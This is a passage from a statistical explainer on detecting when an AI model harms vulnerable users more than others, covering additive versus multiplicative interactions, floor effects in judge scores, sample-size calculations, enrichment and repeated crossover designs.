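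Such results, which Domingue and colleagues call false discoveries, are false only as claims about log-odds. In the table above, the straight-line model reproduces all four risks exactly, and B does cause five times as many extra cases per vulnerable user. Their warning applies to researchers who take that result as evidence that vulnerability changes how a person responds.

### Relative excess risk due to interaction

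Researchers sometimes know only ratios. In a case-control study, for example, they compare people who came to harm with people who did not, which doesn't reveal how common the harm is. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) recovers the direction of the additive interaction. Researchers divide each group's risk by the risk in the group with neither factor, here ordinary users of model A, and calculate

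RERI = RR(both) − RR(vulnerable only) − RR(model B only) + 1 = 20 − 10 − 3 + 1 = 8.

A positive RERI means a positive additive interaction. Multiplying the RERI by the baseline risk converts it into absolute risk, as *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains. Here, 8 × 1% gives the 8 percentage points calculated earlier.

The size of a RERI can mislead without the baseline risk. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, the interaction adds 2 points of risk for both men and women, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because women's baseline risk is half as high.

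Odds ratios approximate risk ratios only when the outcome is rare (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023). Harm is not rare among vulnerable users of model B, so using odds ratios would give 24.75 − 11 − 3.06 + 1, or about 11.7 instead of 8.

If nothing confounds the effect of either factor, a RERI above 1 means that there must be some people who would be harmed with both factors present but not with either one alone. In the example, they make up at least 20% − 10% − 3% = 7% of the population. Randomising the model does not remove confounding from the effect of vulnerability.

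### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) worked out which interactions depend on the scale. In a hypothetical memory experiment, the share of correct answers falls faster between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. This does not show that people forget faster in that condition, because correct answers only indicate how much information people have retained, and the curve linking the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

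Psychologists call such interactions removable. More than three decades later, *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) still used Loftus's argument to correct mistaken conclusions about forgetting and ageing.

A crossover interaction remains under every rescaling that keeps outcomes in the same order. In the earlier examples, the ranking of the models reversed between groups, but the ranking of the groups can also reverse between models. Suppose switching from A to B raises the risk from 3% to 5% among ordinary users and from 2% to 10% among vulnerable users. Vulnerable users then have a lower risk than ordinary users with A and a higher risk with B. No order-preserving scale can make the two increases equal, because the range from 2% to 10% contains the range from 3% to 5%. An interaction also remains when the choice of model affects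 only one group, because rescaling can't turn zero effect into a positive one.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table is always uninterpretable. In the opening example, the two differences between models add up to 2 + 10 = 12 points, and the two differences between groups add up to 9 + 17 = 26. The interaction is 8, the smallest of the three, so a change of scale can remove it.

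Gail and Simon (1985) use a narrower definition, which requires the treatment's effect to have opposite directions in different groups. The rise from 2% to 10% doesn't meet this definition because B is worse for both groups. Their definition is more useful for choosing a model, since A is still safer for both groups. But how much the effect differs between groups can matter even when its direction is the same, for instance if B has benefits that would justify 2 extra points of risk but not 10.

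VanderWeele and Knol describe a test for a crossover between two groups at the 5% level, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies wholly above zero in one group and wholly below zero in the other. Evidence of an interaction is often not evidence of a crossover. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ordinary interaction test comparing American patients with others gave p = 0.049, but Gail and Simon's crossover test gave p = 0.40, according to *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions*. Crossover tests have less power than interaction tests, so the p-value of 0.40 does not rule out a crossover.

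### Floors, ceilings and uneven steps

Many AI evaluations record a judge's score instead of a yes-or-no outcome. Kempermann and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7, and SIM-VAIL, a test of chatbots with simulated users, uses 1 to 10. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) assumes that the judge has a continuous impression of what it is rating, and that cut points divide this impression into bands, one for each score.

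The bands can create an interaction. Suppose impressions of harm have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The judge scores any impression below 1.0 as a 1, gives a 2 starting at 1.0, and adds a point for each further half unit, up to a 7 at 3.5. Switching to model B raises the mean impression by one unit in both groups.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean impression, ordinary users | 0 | 1 | 1 |
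| Mean impression, vulnerable users | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mean score, ordinary users | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Mean score, vulnerable users | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The effect now looks twice as large for vulnerable users because the scale has a floor. With model A, 84% of ordinary users' conversations get the lowest score, 1, whether the replies were merely harmless or actively steered someone towards help. Much of the change in these conversations happens below the lowest cut point, so it doesn't affect the scores. Evaluators should expect floors because most replies from current models are harmless. A floor produces the same pattern they are looking for, a larger effect for vulnerable users.

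A ceiling usually has the opposite effect. Suppose severity rises by 4 for both groups, from 8 to 12 for vulnerable users and from 3 to 7 for others, but scores stop at 10. The scores rise by 2 and 4, so B seems to affect vulnerable users less. If severity instead rose from 8 to 14 and from 3 to 5, both scores would rise by 2 and the ceiling would hide a real interaction. Uneven steps between scores can have either effect, since a judge may move readily from 2 to 3 but require much graver harm to move from 6 to 7.

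Language-model judges use rating scales unevenly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that their quality ratings cluster near the top, with preferred answers often scoring above 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly lower. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided extreme scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a one-level difference between essays in the human marks corresponded to a difference of only 0.29 to 0.44 levels in the judges' marks. Noise in the human marks explains part of this, since a one-level difference in one human rater's marks corresponded to a difference of only 0.50 levels in another's.

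Compressing scores evenly across the whole scale would shrink an interaction between user and model but not create one, whereas compressing scores near one end can create one. Judge error also depends on what is being rated. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared judges with human ratings on a 1–7 scale. The average error exceeded half a point in 97% of judge designs for toxicity, but in only 3% for sentiment.

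Domingue and colleagues simulated outcomes with a floor and no true interaction. Ordinary regression produced false interactions even at modest sample sizes, and larger samples made them more common. A Tobit model, which treats a score at the floor as "this low or lower", kept the false positive rate at the expected 5%.

For judge scores, the usual check is an ordinal model, which estimates the cut points from the data instead of assuming equal steps:

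P(score ≥ k) = F(β₁B + β₂V + β₃BV − τₖ).

Here τₖ is the cut point for score k, and F is a normal or logistic curve that converts the result into a probability. In the example with the floor, this model would estimate the same one-unit effect in both groups and an interaction β₃ of about zero. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial and free software. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that also accounts for some judges being stricter than others. If an interaction appears in the average scores but not in the ordinal model, uneven use of the scale is a likely explanation.

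An ordinal model assumes a shape for the distribution of hidden impressions. Rohrer and Arslan cite research in which assuming a skewed distribution removed an apparent decline in American women's happiness. The version above also applies the same cut points to both groups. That may be wrong when a judge knows who the user is, as in Kempermann and colleagues' study, where the instructions allowed different scores for users with different vulnerability. Domingue and colleagues are more pessimistic about totals added up from many questions, because the unevenness in those totals is usually unknown and hard to correct.

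An ordinal result of zero also does not mean that the groups suffer equally. If a score of 5 or more marks serious harm, then in the same example B raises the share of such scores by 34 percentage points among vulnerable users and by 6 among others. If the cut-off is 2 instead, the increase is smaller among vulnerable users (24 points) than among others (34 points). An evaluator who wants to count serious cases should decide which scores count as serious before seeing the results.

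### Reporting both scales

VanderWeele and Knol recommend almost always reporting both additive and multiplicative interactions, with confidence intervals, along with either the risk in each of the four groups or ratios that all use the same reference group. Ratios with separate reference groups hide differences in baseline risk. For example, a reader told only that B triples the risk for ordinary users and doubles it for vulnerable ones could not tell that vulnerable users face ten times the risk to begin with.

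Using two scales gives analysts two chances to find the result they want, and an interaction almost always exists on at least one of them. Model B's developer could truthfully announce that switching to B has a smaller relative effect on vulnerable users than on others, while a critic could truthfully announce that it adds more risk for vulnerable users. Reporting only one scale does not prevent this, because an analyst can still try both and publish one. If the analyst publishes all four risks, any reader can calculate the result on the other scale.

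Analysts can still choose which result to emphasise, so they should name the main scale before seeing the data and base that choice on the decision the result will inform. For a decision about releasing a model or protecting a group of users, that will normally be the additive scale. For judge scores, evaluators can publish how many conversations received each score, for each model and each group, so that others can fit an ordinal model or apply a different cut-off. Two summary numbers aren't enough, because any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order gives another possible scale.

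## How many people are needed to detect an interaction

Suppose model B raises a harm score by half a standard deviation among vulnerable users, who make up 2% of all users, and has no effect on anyone else. Evaluators randomly assign half the participants in a trial to model A and half to model B, and want 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 313,600 participants to detect B's average effect. They need about 6,400 to detect the interaction, or about 500 if half the participants are vulnerable.

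Researchers often hear the opposite, that interactions are much harder to detect than average effects. Both statements follow from the same formulas.

### Standard errors in a balanced trial

Let σ be the standard deviation of harm scores among people in the same group who use the same model, and assume that it is equal everywhere. The mean of n people's scores has a variance (the square of its standard error) of σ²/n. If N people split equally between two models, each mean comes from N/2 people, so the variance of the difference is

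σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N,

and the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N.

If those people also divide equally into two groups, the interaction combines four means of N/4 people each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, which is twice as large.

For 80% power, the true effect must lie about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This is the 1.96 needed for significance plus another 0.84, because 80% of estimates fall no more than 0.84 standard errors short of the true value. The required numbers are therefore

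average effect: N = (2.8 × 2σ / effect)²

interaction, equal groups: N = (2.8 × 4σ / interaction)².

In the example, the average effect is 2% of 0.5σ, or 0.01σ, so N = (5.6/0.01)² = 313,600. With equal groups, detecting the 0.5σ interaction requires (11.2/0.5)², or about 502 people.

### The factor of 16

Detecting an interaction can require 16 times as many people as detecting an average effect (Gelman, 2018, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size would require four times as many people. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which multiplies the required number by four again.

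The doubled standard error follows from arithmetic, but the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect is a judgement about typical effects in fields such as psychology and medicine. Gelman (2023) works through other cases in a follow-up post. The table converts them into standard deviations and adds the number of people needed for 80% power.

| B's effect in each half of users | Average effect | Interaction | People needed for average | People needed for interaction | Factor |
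|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ and 0.15σ | 0.2σ | 0.1σ | 784 | 12,544 | 16 |
| 0.30σ and 0.10σ | 0.2σ | 0.2σ | 784 | 3,136 | 4 |
| 0.40σ and 0 | 0.2σ | 0.4σ | 784 | 784 | 1 |

*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) found the same pattern in simulated medical trials. Detecting an interaction twice as large as the overall effect took no more people than detecting the overall effect. An interaction as large as the overall effect took four times as many people, and one less than 20% as large took at least 100 times as many.

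Some statisticians object that interactions are no harder to detect than main effects. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a brain research unit in Cambridge, includes simulated experiments in which both have equal power. The disagreement arises because the tutorial standardises both factors, which for two equal groups means coding them as −1 and +1, and gives every regression coefficient the same size. With this coding, the AI model's coefficient is half its average effect, while the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference of differences. Equal coefficients therefore imply an interaction twice as large as the average effect, as in the last row of the table.

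In *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, Jones (2025) simulated a trial of two treatments and found 82% to 83% power for both main effects and the interaction. This result depends on neither treatment having any effect without the other. Jones calls that case contrived, and it may be for two drugs, but harm confined to vulnerable users has the same structure, because switching to model B has no effect unless the user is vulnerable.

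### Why significant results exaggerate

A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. The true interaction is then 0.7 times the standard error of its estimate, but an estimate must be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Gelman calculates that significant estimates average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. About 4% of significant estimates would have the wrong sign.

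The same thing happens with concentrated harm if the trial is too small. Among 1,000 proportionally recruited people, about 20 are vulnerable, and the interaction has a standard error of 0.45σ. The true value is 0.5σ, but an estimate must exceed 0.89σ to be significant, so the trial has only about 20% power. The significant estimates average 1.1σ, so evaluators who published only those would, on average, report more than twice the real harm.

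Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible interactions, of which 200 exist. With 10% power, they detect 20 of these, while 40 of the other 800 (5%) are significant by chance. Only a third of their significant results are real, compared with 80% if they had 80% power. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) uses this reasoning to explain why only 8 of 41 interactions replicated in psychology and economics, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is a plausible cause, but the same record could have arisen because researchers searched their data for an interaction after failing to find a main effect.

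Gelman warns against exactly that rescue. In a trial that could barely detect the average effect, the interactions are mostly noise.

### An effect that the moderator removes

Psychologists often find an effect in one study and then look for a condition that removes it. Simonsohn (2014), on the blog Data Colada, gives a rule that doesn't depend on the size of the effect. If the condition removes the effect completely, the second study needs twice as many people per cell as the first. It also has four cells instead of two, so it needs four times as many people in total.

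The rule follows from the same variances. With n people per cell, the first study's estimate of an effect d has a variance of 2σ²/n. In the second study, the effect is d in one group and zero in the other, so the interaction is also d, but its estimate has a variance of 4σ²/n. Doubling the number of people per cell in the second study reduces that variance to 2σ²/n. Without the doubling, the second study would have 51% power if the first had 80%.

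If the moderator removes only 70% of the effect, the interaction is 0.7d and the second study needs about four times as many people per cell as the first. Because the second study also has twice as many cells, a first study with 100 people would need a follow-up with 800.

Simonsohn's fourfold increase and the factor of 1 in Gelman's last row describe the same trial. Gelman compares the interaction with the average effect over everyone, which is smaller because half the people are unaffected. Simonsohn compares it with the effect in the affected group alone. In the running example, evaluators need about 126 people to detect the harm if they recruit only vulnerable users, and about 502 to detect the interaction if they recruit two equal groups.

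The trial with 126 people can show that B harms vulnerable users more than A does, but it can't show that other users are spared. Testing each group separately and finding a significant effect in only one doesn't show this either. Suppose B harms everyone by 0.2σ, and 20 of the 1,000 people in a trial are vulnerable. The test among the other 980 has 88% power, while the test among the vulnerable has 7%. The most likely result is a significant effect only among the 980, which would wrongly suggest that vulnerable users are safe. In simulations by Brookes and colleagues, separate tests indicated a difference between groups in 7% to 66% of trials where none existed, while the interaction test did so in the expected 5%.

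The number of people needed also depends on what counts as a typical interaction. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, sort interactions by shape. Schweizer and Köppel report that the resulting sample sizes for 80% power are 256 people for a typical reversal, 1,024 for an effect that disappears in one group and 5,575 for an effect that only shrinks. These figures assume that interactions of this last kind are only a quarter to a fifth as large as a median main effect, which Schweizer and Köppel point out may underestimate real interactions.

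### When the vulnerable group is small

Most groups of concern are much smaller than half of users. If a share p of the sample is vulnerable, each model has Np/2 vulnerable users and N(1 − p)/2 others. Adding the variances of the four means gives

4σ²/(Np) + 4σ²/(N(1 − p)) = 4σ²/(Np(1 − p)),

so the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√(Np(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 this is 4σ/√N, as before. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the general version, in which each cell may have its own variance, and notes that the smallest cell dominates the sum. A large trial can therefore be uninformative about a small group.

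If 2% of users are vulnerable (p = 0.02), detecting an interaction of 0.5σ requires (5.6/0.5)²/(0.02 × 0.98) = 6,400 people. Of these, 128 are vulnerable, almost the same number as in the trial with vulnerable users alone. The other 6,272 add little noise to the comparison because their means are estimated precisely.

The average effect needs 49 times as many people. If the harm falls only on a share p of users, the ratio is

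people needed for interaction / people needed for average effect = p/(1 − p).

As the group gets smaller, both the interaction and the average effect become harder to detect, but the average effect does so much faster because it shrinks in proportion to p. Harm concentrated in a known minority is therefore always easier to detect as an interaction than as an average effect, provided the variances are equal. The 6,400-person trial has 80% power for the interaction and about 7% for the average effect, barely above the 5% expected if B did no harm.

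The reverse is true of a mild difference between large groups. In the first row of the table above, B harms half of users by 0.25σ and the other half by 0.15σ. Detecting the average effect takes 784 people, but detecting the interaction takes 12,544. That is nearly twice as many as for the concentrated harm, even though an even split makes the smaller group as large as possible.

The comparison depends on how B affects other users. If B also harms them by 0.05σ, a tenth as much as it harms vulnerable users, the average effect rises to 0.059σ and detecting it requires about 9,000 people. The interaction falls to 0.45σ and requires about 7,900. If B instead benefits other users by 0.01σ, the average effect is 0.0002σ and detecting it would require 784 million people, while detecting the interaction would require about 6,200. In general, the interaction is easier to detect when it is more than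 1/√(p(1 − p)) times as large as the average effect. This threshold is 2 when the groups are the same size and about 7 when one group is 2% of users.

If a small trial finds no interaction, one may still exist. In simulations reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method for finding unequal treatment of subgroups detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" if the test finds no significant gap, and publishing the smallest gap the test could have detected.

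All these calculations assume that the evaluators know who is vulnerable. If they don't, they cannot calculate the interaction or recruit extra vulnerable people. They can only test the average effect, which requires 313,600 people. They can test many traits to look for one that marks the vulnerable group, but each test adds a chance of a false alarm, so they need a stricter threshold and more people. A trait that only partly overlaps with the real vulnerability also weakens the result, for the same reason a poor questionnaire does.

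### Recruiting more vulnerable people

Enrichment means recruiting so that a small group makes up a larger share of the trial than of the population. The table compares four trials that each have 80% power in the running example. The last column assumes that evaluators find vulnerable people by screening the general population.

| Design | Vulnerable | Others | Total in trial | People screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
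| Proportional sample | 128 | 6,272 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Moderate enrichment | 150 | 766 | 916 | 7,500 |
| Two equal groups | 251 | 251 | 502 | 12,550 |
| Vulnerable users only (no interaction test) | 126 | 0 | 126 | 6,300 |

Equal groups minimise the number of people in the trial but almost double the number screened. They make sense if a month of supervised chatbot use is expensive and a questionnaire is cheap, or if a clinic can refer patients directly. Moderate enrichment makes the trial 86% smaller and requires only 17% more screening.

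The same arithmetic applies to audits of AI systems. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a system that fails in 15% of tasks for a group that accounts for 1% of use and in 2% of other tasks, when the permitted rate is 5%. The system passes an audit of 400 randomly drawn tasks 85% of the time. It almost always passes an audit of 1,600, because a larger sample measures the overall failure rate more precisely, and that rate is well below 5%. To have an 80% chance of approving a group whose failure rate is acceptable, auditors need 312 tasks from that group. If they draw tasks in proportion to use, they need 31,200 in total. They need far fewer if they sample each group separately, but deVadoss stresses that someone must fix the list of groups in advance.

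An enriched sample no longer resembles the population. In the trial with two equal groups, the plain difference between models averages 0.25σ, which is 25 times the true average effect of 0.01σ. To correct this, evaluators estimate B's effect in each group and weight the results by each group's share of the population:

0.02 × 0.5σ + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01σ.

This is the same as weighting each vulnerable participant by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each other participant by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The interaction does not need this correction because it compares the two groups without averaging over them.

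Reweighting removes the bias but does not make the average precise. Almost all the weight falls on the 251 other users, so the corrected average is about as precise as one from a proportional trial with 261 people. The correction also depends on the population share. If 4% of users are vulnerable instead of 2%, the true average effect is twice as large. It also assumes that recruits are typical of their group, which may be false if a psychiatric clinic refers patients who are more severely ill than most vulnerable users.

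*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows the bias and the repair with real test results. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects of very different sizes. When Qiu gave each eligible project an equal chance of selection, the systems' average scores were 3 to 4 percentage points too low. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the error.

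### Errors in measuring the trait

Suppose a questionnaire flags 80% of vulnerable users and 5% of everyone else. If 2% of the population is vulnerable, the questionnaire correctly flags 1.6% of the population and wrongly flags 4.9%, so only about a quarter of flagged users are vulnerable. The difference in B's effect between flagged and unflagged users is then 0.12σ, instead of the 0.5σ between vulnerable users and everyone else.

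Measuring a trait imperfectly multiplies the number of people needed by 1/r², where r is the correlation between the measured trait and the true one. Here r is 0.43, so the factor is about 5.5, and a proportional trial would need about 35,300 people instead of 6,400.

Enrichment is more sensitive to errors in the questionnaire. A trial with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged users needs about 8,600 people, compared with 502 if the questionnaire were perfect, because most flagged users are not vulnerable. Eliminating false alarms would remove nearly all of this increase. If the questionnaire still missed a fifth of vulnerable users but never flagged anyone else, 506 people would be enough. If it found every vulnerable user but kept its 5% false alarm rate, the trial would still need about 6,000. For a rare trait, evaluators should therefore confirm positive results, for example with a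 clinical interview, before trying to reduce missed cases.

The MRC CBU simulations show that noise in both factors weakens the estimate of an interaction more than that of a main effect, because multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. A randomised trial removes the noise from one factor, since evaluators know which model they assigned, but they don't control how much people use it. If half of those assigned to model B never open it, every effect of assignment is roughly halved and the trial needs four times as many people.

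### Rare yes-or-no harms

Many serious harms, such as a hospital admission, either happen or don't. An outcome with risk q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is large compared with the changes in risk that matter. Suppose vulnerable users have a 1% risk of admission with model A and a 2% risk with model B, while other users have a 0.1% risk with either model. Model B doubles the risk for vulnerable users, but the increase is only about 0.08 standard deviations.

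To detect it, evaluators need about 4,600 vulnerable people, compared with 126 in the running example. A trial of the interaction needs about 9,900 people in two equal groups, or about 232,000 in a proportional sample. A trial of the average effect needs about a million. The interaction is still easier to detect than the average effect, but by a factor of four instead of 49. The factor is smaller because the variances are no longer equal. Other users add little noise to the average because admissions are so rare among them.

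A study in which nobody is harmed may provide very little evidence of safety. If 20 vulnerable users each have a 1% risk of harm, there is an 82% chance that none is harmed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, it takes 299 independent tests to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. Kaur also considers whether 520 tests without a failure are evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. That result is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it only slightly favors the lower rate.

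Evaluators can gain statistical power by measuring a more common outcome that leads to the serious harm, such as lost sleep or skipped medication. Their conclusion then depends on how well that outcome predicts the serious harm.

### Conversations are not people

Running more conversations is much cheaper than recruiting more people, and evaluators may be tempted to count each conversation as a participant. Conversations with the same person, or from the same written profile, tend to have similar results. If each of several people contributes m conversations, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent conversations by the design effect,

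1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people.

Suppose evaluators write 40 user profiles, half of them vulnerable, assign half of each group to each model and run 100 conversations per profile, for a total of 4,000. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so these conversations are worth about 130 independent ones. That is well short of the 502 they need and gives roughly 30% power. Running more conversations with the same profiles could never raise the effective number above 40/0.3, or about 133, so the evaluators would have to add profiles to exceed it.

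A test score can be much less precise when many of the items share a template. Qiu tested a model on grade-school mathematics problems built from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw contained ten versions of each of ten templates. Repeating a judge's rating also adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item gave as much information as one to two independent ratings.

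If one language model plays all the users, the effective sample size can be even smaller than the number of profiles. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that responses from a single model share the same parameters and training, so they are not independent the way different people's responses are. Treating them as separate participants makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Repeated measurement is more useful when each person tries both models, because differences between people that affect both scores cancel out. If a person's scores with the two models have a correlation of r, the variance of the interaction estimate is multiplied by (1 − r)/2. With r = 0.5, the trial with two equal groups needs 126 people instead of 502. Sommet and colleagues found in simulations that designs of this kind raised power by 75% without more participants. The drawback is that harm from one model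 can persist after a person switches to the other. Someone who stops taking medication while using model B will not be in the same condition when they start using model A the next month.

### Simulating the trial in advance

The formulas assume equal variances, accurate traits and no dropouts. Evaluators can relax these assumptions by simulating the trial:

1. They write a program that creates imaginary participants with the expected share of vulnerable users, questionnaire errors and distribution of harm scores.
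2. The program assigns the models at random and adds the smallest difference in harm that the evaluators would not want to miss.
3. It runs the planned analysis and records whether the interaction is significant.
4. It repeats this thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power, and the evaluators increase the number of participants until it is high enough.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Running the simulation with no true interaction can also reveal a faulty analysis, such as one that mistakes a floor in the scores for an interaction, because more than 5% of the results would be significant. Gelman considers simulation more trustworthy and flexible than the formula, though the formula is better for understanding why the answer is what it is.

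*Power Analyses for Interaction Effects in Cross-Sectional Regressions* (Baranger, Finsaas and colleagues, 2023) introduces InteractionPoweR, a free software package that calculates power for common cases and accounts for the trait's reliability and its correlation with other variables. In one example from its documentation on CRAN, a public software library, the trait has only two values and the outcome is a five-point rating. With 350 participants, there is 81% power to detect a correlation of 0.15 between the interaction term and the rating.

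A simulation will recommend too few participants if it assumes too large an effect or too little variation between people. In *Interaction analyses*, Baranger advises against taking the expected effect from a small pilot study, because a pilot that finds a significant effect has probably exaggerated it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that language models' answers vary much less than people's, so using them to plan a study makes its statistical power look much higher than it is. If simulated users' scores have half the standard deviation of real people's, the simulation will recommend a quarter of the participants the trial needs.

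## Telling lasting differences between people from chance

A randomised trial with 6,400 participants can show that model B harms vulnerable users more than others on average, but it can't identify the people B harmed. Each participant uses only one model, so nobody knows how they would have fared with the other. Someone who does badly with B may have been harmed by it or may just have had a difficult month.

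### What a single exposure leaves open

In *Individual response to treatment*, Senn (2004) imagines that 1,000 patients with erectile dysfunction each try a new drug once, and that it works for 700 of them. The drug may always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it may work 70% of the time for every patient. The results fit both explanations, and anything in between.

Model B might cause 300 of 1,000 people to sleep badly after an evening's use. If B always affects the same 300 people, a company could protect them by giving them a different model. If B gives everyone a three-in-ten chance of sleeping badly, the company has no reason to treat those 300 differently.

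Letting each person try both treatments once doesn't show who benefits more, because measurements also vary by chance. In another of Senn's examples, 32 asthma patients try two drugs, and 24 of them breathe better with the first by at least 200 ml, the smallest difference that matters clinically. The first drug could still be better for every patient, not just three-quarters of them. Suppose its true advantage is 250 ml for everyone, and each measurement varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or 141 ml, and 36% of patients would fall short of 200 ml by chance.

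Counting people above a threshold can also mislead because a trivial effect can push borderline cases over it, as *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* (2025) describes in Alzheimer's trials. If B adds 2 points to everyone's harm score and evaluators count 50 or more as harm, B will seem to have harmed only the people who would have scored 48 or 49 with A.

Researchers have made the same mistake with groups. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol, death rates were higher with the drug than with placebo at 10 of 31 centres, and one team took this as a sign that the drug harmed certain kinds of patients. Senn and a colleague reanalysed the data and found no variation between centres beyond chance. The centres were so small that chance alone would produce about 10 such reversals.

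### Using each model twice

Senn argues that only a repeated crossover trial can tell lasting differences from chance. Each person uses each treatment at least twice, in random order, which gives at least two comparisons per person. If the asthma patients' responses are lasting, the same 24 will pass the threshold in both rounds. If the responses are pure chance, about 18 will pass twice, 12 once and 2 never. Either way, about 24 pass in each round, so one round can't distinguish the two cases.

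For harm scores, write D₁ and D₂ for one person's B-minus-A differences in the two rounds:

D₁ = τ + b + e₁ and D₂ = τ + b + e₂.

Here τ is the average effect, b is how far this person's lasting effect departs from the average, and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, only b makes a person's two differences resemble each other, so the covariance of D₁ and D₂ across people is the variance of b.

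Suppose the differences have a variance of 1.0 in each round and a correlation of 0.3 between rounds. The covariance is then 0.3, so 0.3 of the variance comes from lasting differences between people and 0.7 is noise. The lasting effects have a standard deviation of √0.3, or 0.55. If they follow a normal curve and B's average effect is 0.3, the most affected 5% of people suffer an effect of at least 1.2, four times the average. An analyst who treated all the variation in a single round as lasting would calculate 1.9 instead of 1.2.

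The same numbers determine how much to trust one person's result. If someone's first difference is 2 points above average, the best estimate of their lasting effect is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points above average. If their differences over two rounds average 2 points above, the estimate rises to 0.9. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) recommends this kind of estimate. It combines a person's own results with everyone else's and gives the person's own more weight as rounds accumulate.

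About 85 people are enough for 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.3. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.60, which is compatible with no lasting differences. Shorter designs do not work, even with more people. *Submitted for Your Consideration* (2012) explains that a design assigning people to the treatment sequences AA, AB, BA or BB can't isolate individual responses because nobody receives both treatments more than once.

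Repeated crossovers are rare even in medicine. One exception is *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (2018), which gives each patient four blood pressure drugs in turn and then repeats two of them. Without the repeats, researchers couldn't tell whether a patient did better on one drug because of the drug or the season.

For chatbots, some of what this method classifies as noise may be real harm. A person might be suicidal during one round and well during the next, and B might be dangerous to them only in the first. Their differences from the two rounds would not match, so the analysis would add this harm to the 0.7. A low correlation shows that B does not reliably affect the same people, but B may still have hurt different people at different times.

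### A ceiling on what traits can explain

Senn points out that differences in response between patients set an upper limit on differences between genetic groups, because patients differ by more than their genes. He concludes that searching for genes that predict response is pointless unless patients respond differently to treatment. Similarly, the variance of the person-by-model interaction limits the variance that any trait-by-model interaction can explain.

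An ordinary randomised trial can give a lower limit on the variance of the lasting effects. In the opening example, the 16-point interaction between two equal-sized groups alone contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 16² = 64. An ordinary trial can therefore show that an interaction exists, but measuring all of it requires repeated crossover.

Senn's advice also works badly for rare groups. In the earlier example, where B harms 2% of users by 0.5σ, the lasting effects have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.5σ)² = 0.0049σ². If noise adds a variance of σ² to each difference, the correlation between rounds would be about 0.005. A repeated crossover would need roughly 330,000 people to detect it, compared with 6,400 for an ordinary trial in which the evaluators knew who was vulnerable. Finding no sign of lasting differences in a small crossover is therefore not a good reason to stop looking for a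 vulnerable minority.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

A cheaper method compares the spread of scores in ordinary trials, in which each person receives one treatment. If B harms everyone by the same amount, scores should be higher with B but no more spread out. If B harms some people much more than others, the spread should usually increase.

To see why this is only "usually", write T for a person's effect, Y(B) − Y(A). Since Y(B) = Y(A) + T,

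Var[Y(B)] = Var[Y(A)] + Var(T) + 2Cov[Y(A), T].

The two variances are equal if T is the same for everyone, because the last two terms are then zero. They are also equal if the covariance is −½Var(T). For example, half of users might score 20 with A and 40 with B, while the other half score 40 with A and 20 with B. In a trial, the group given A and the group given B would have the same mean and spread, although switching models changes every person's score by 20 points.

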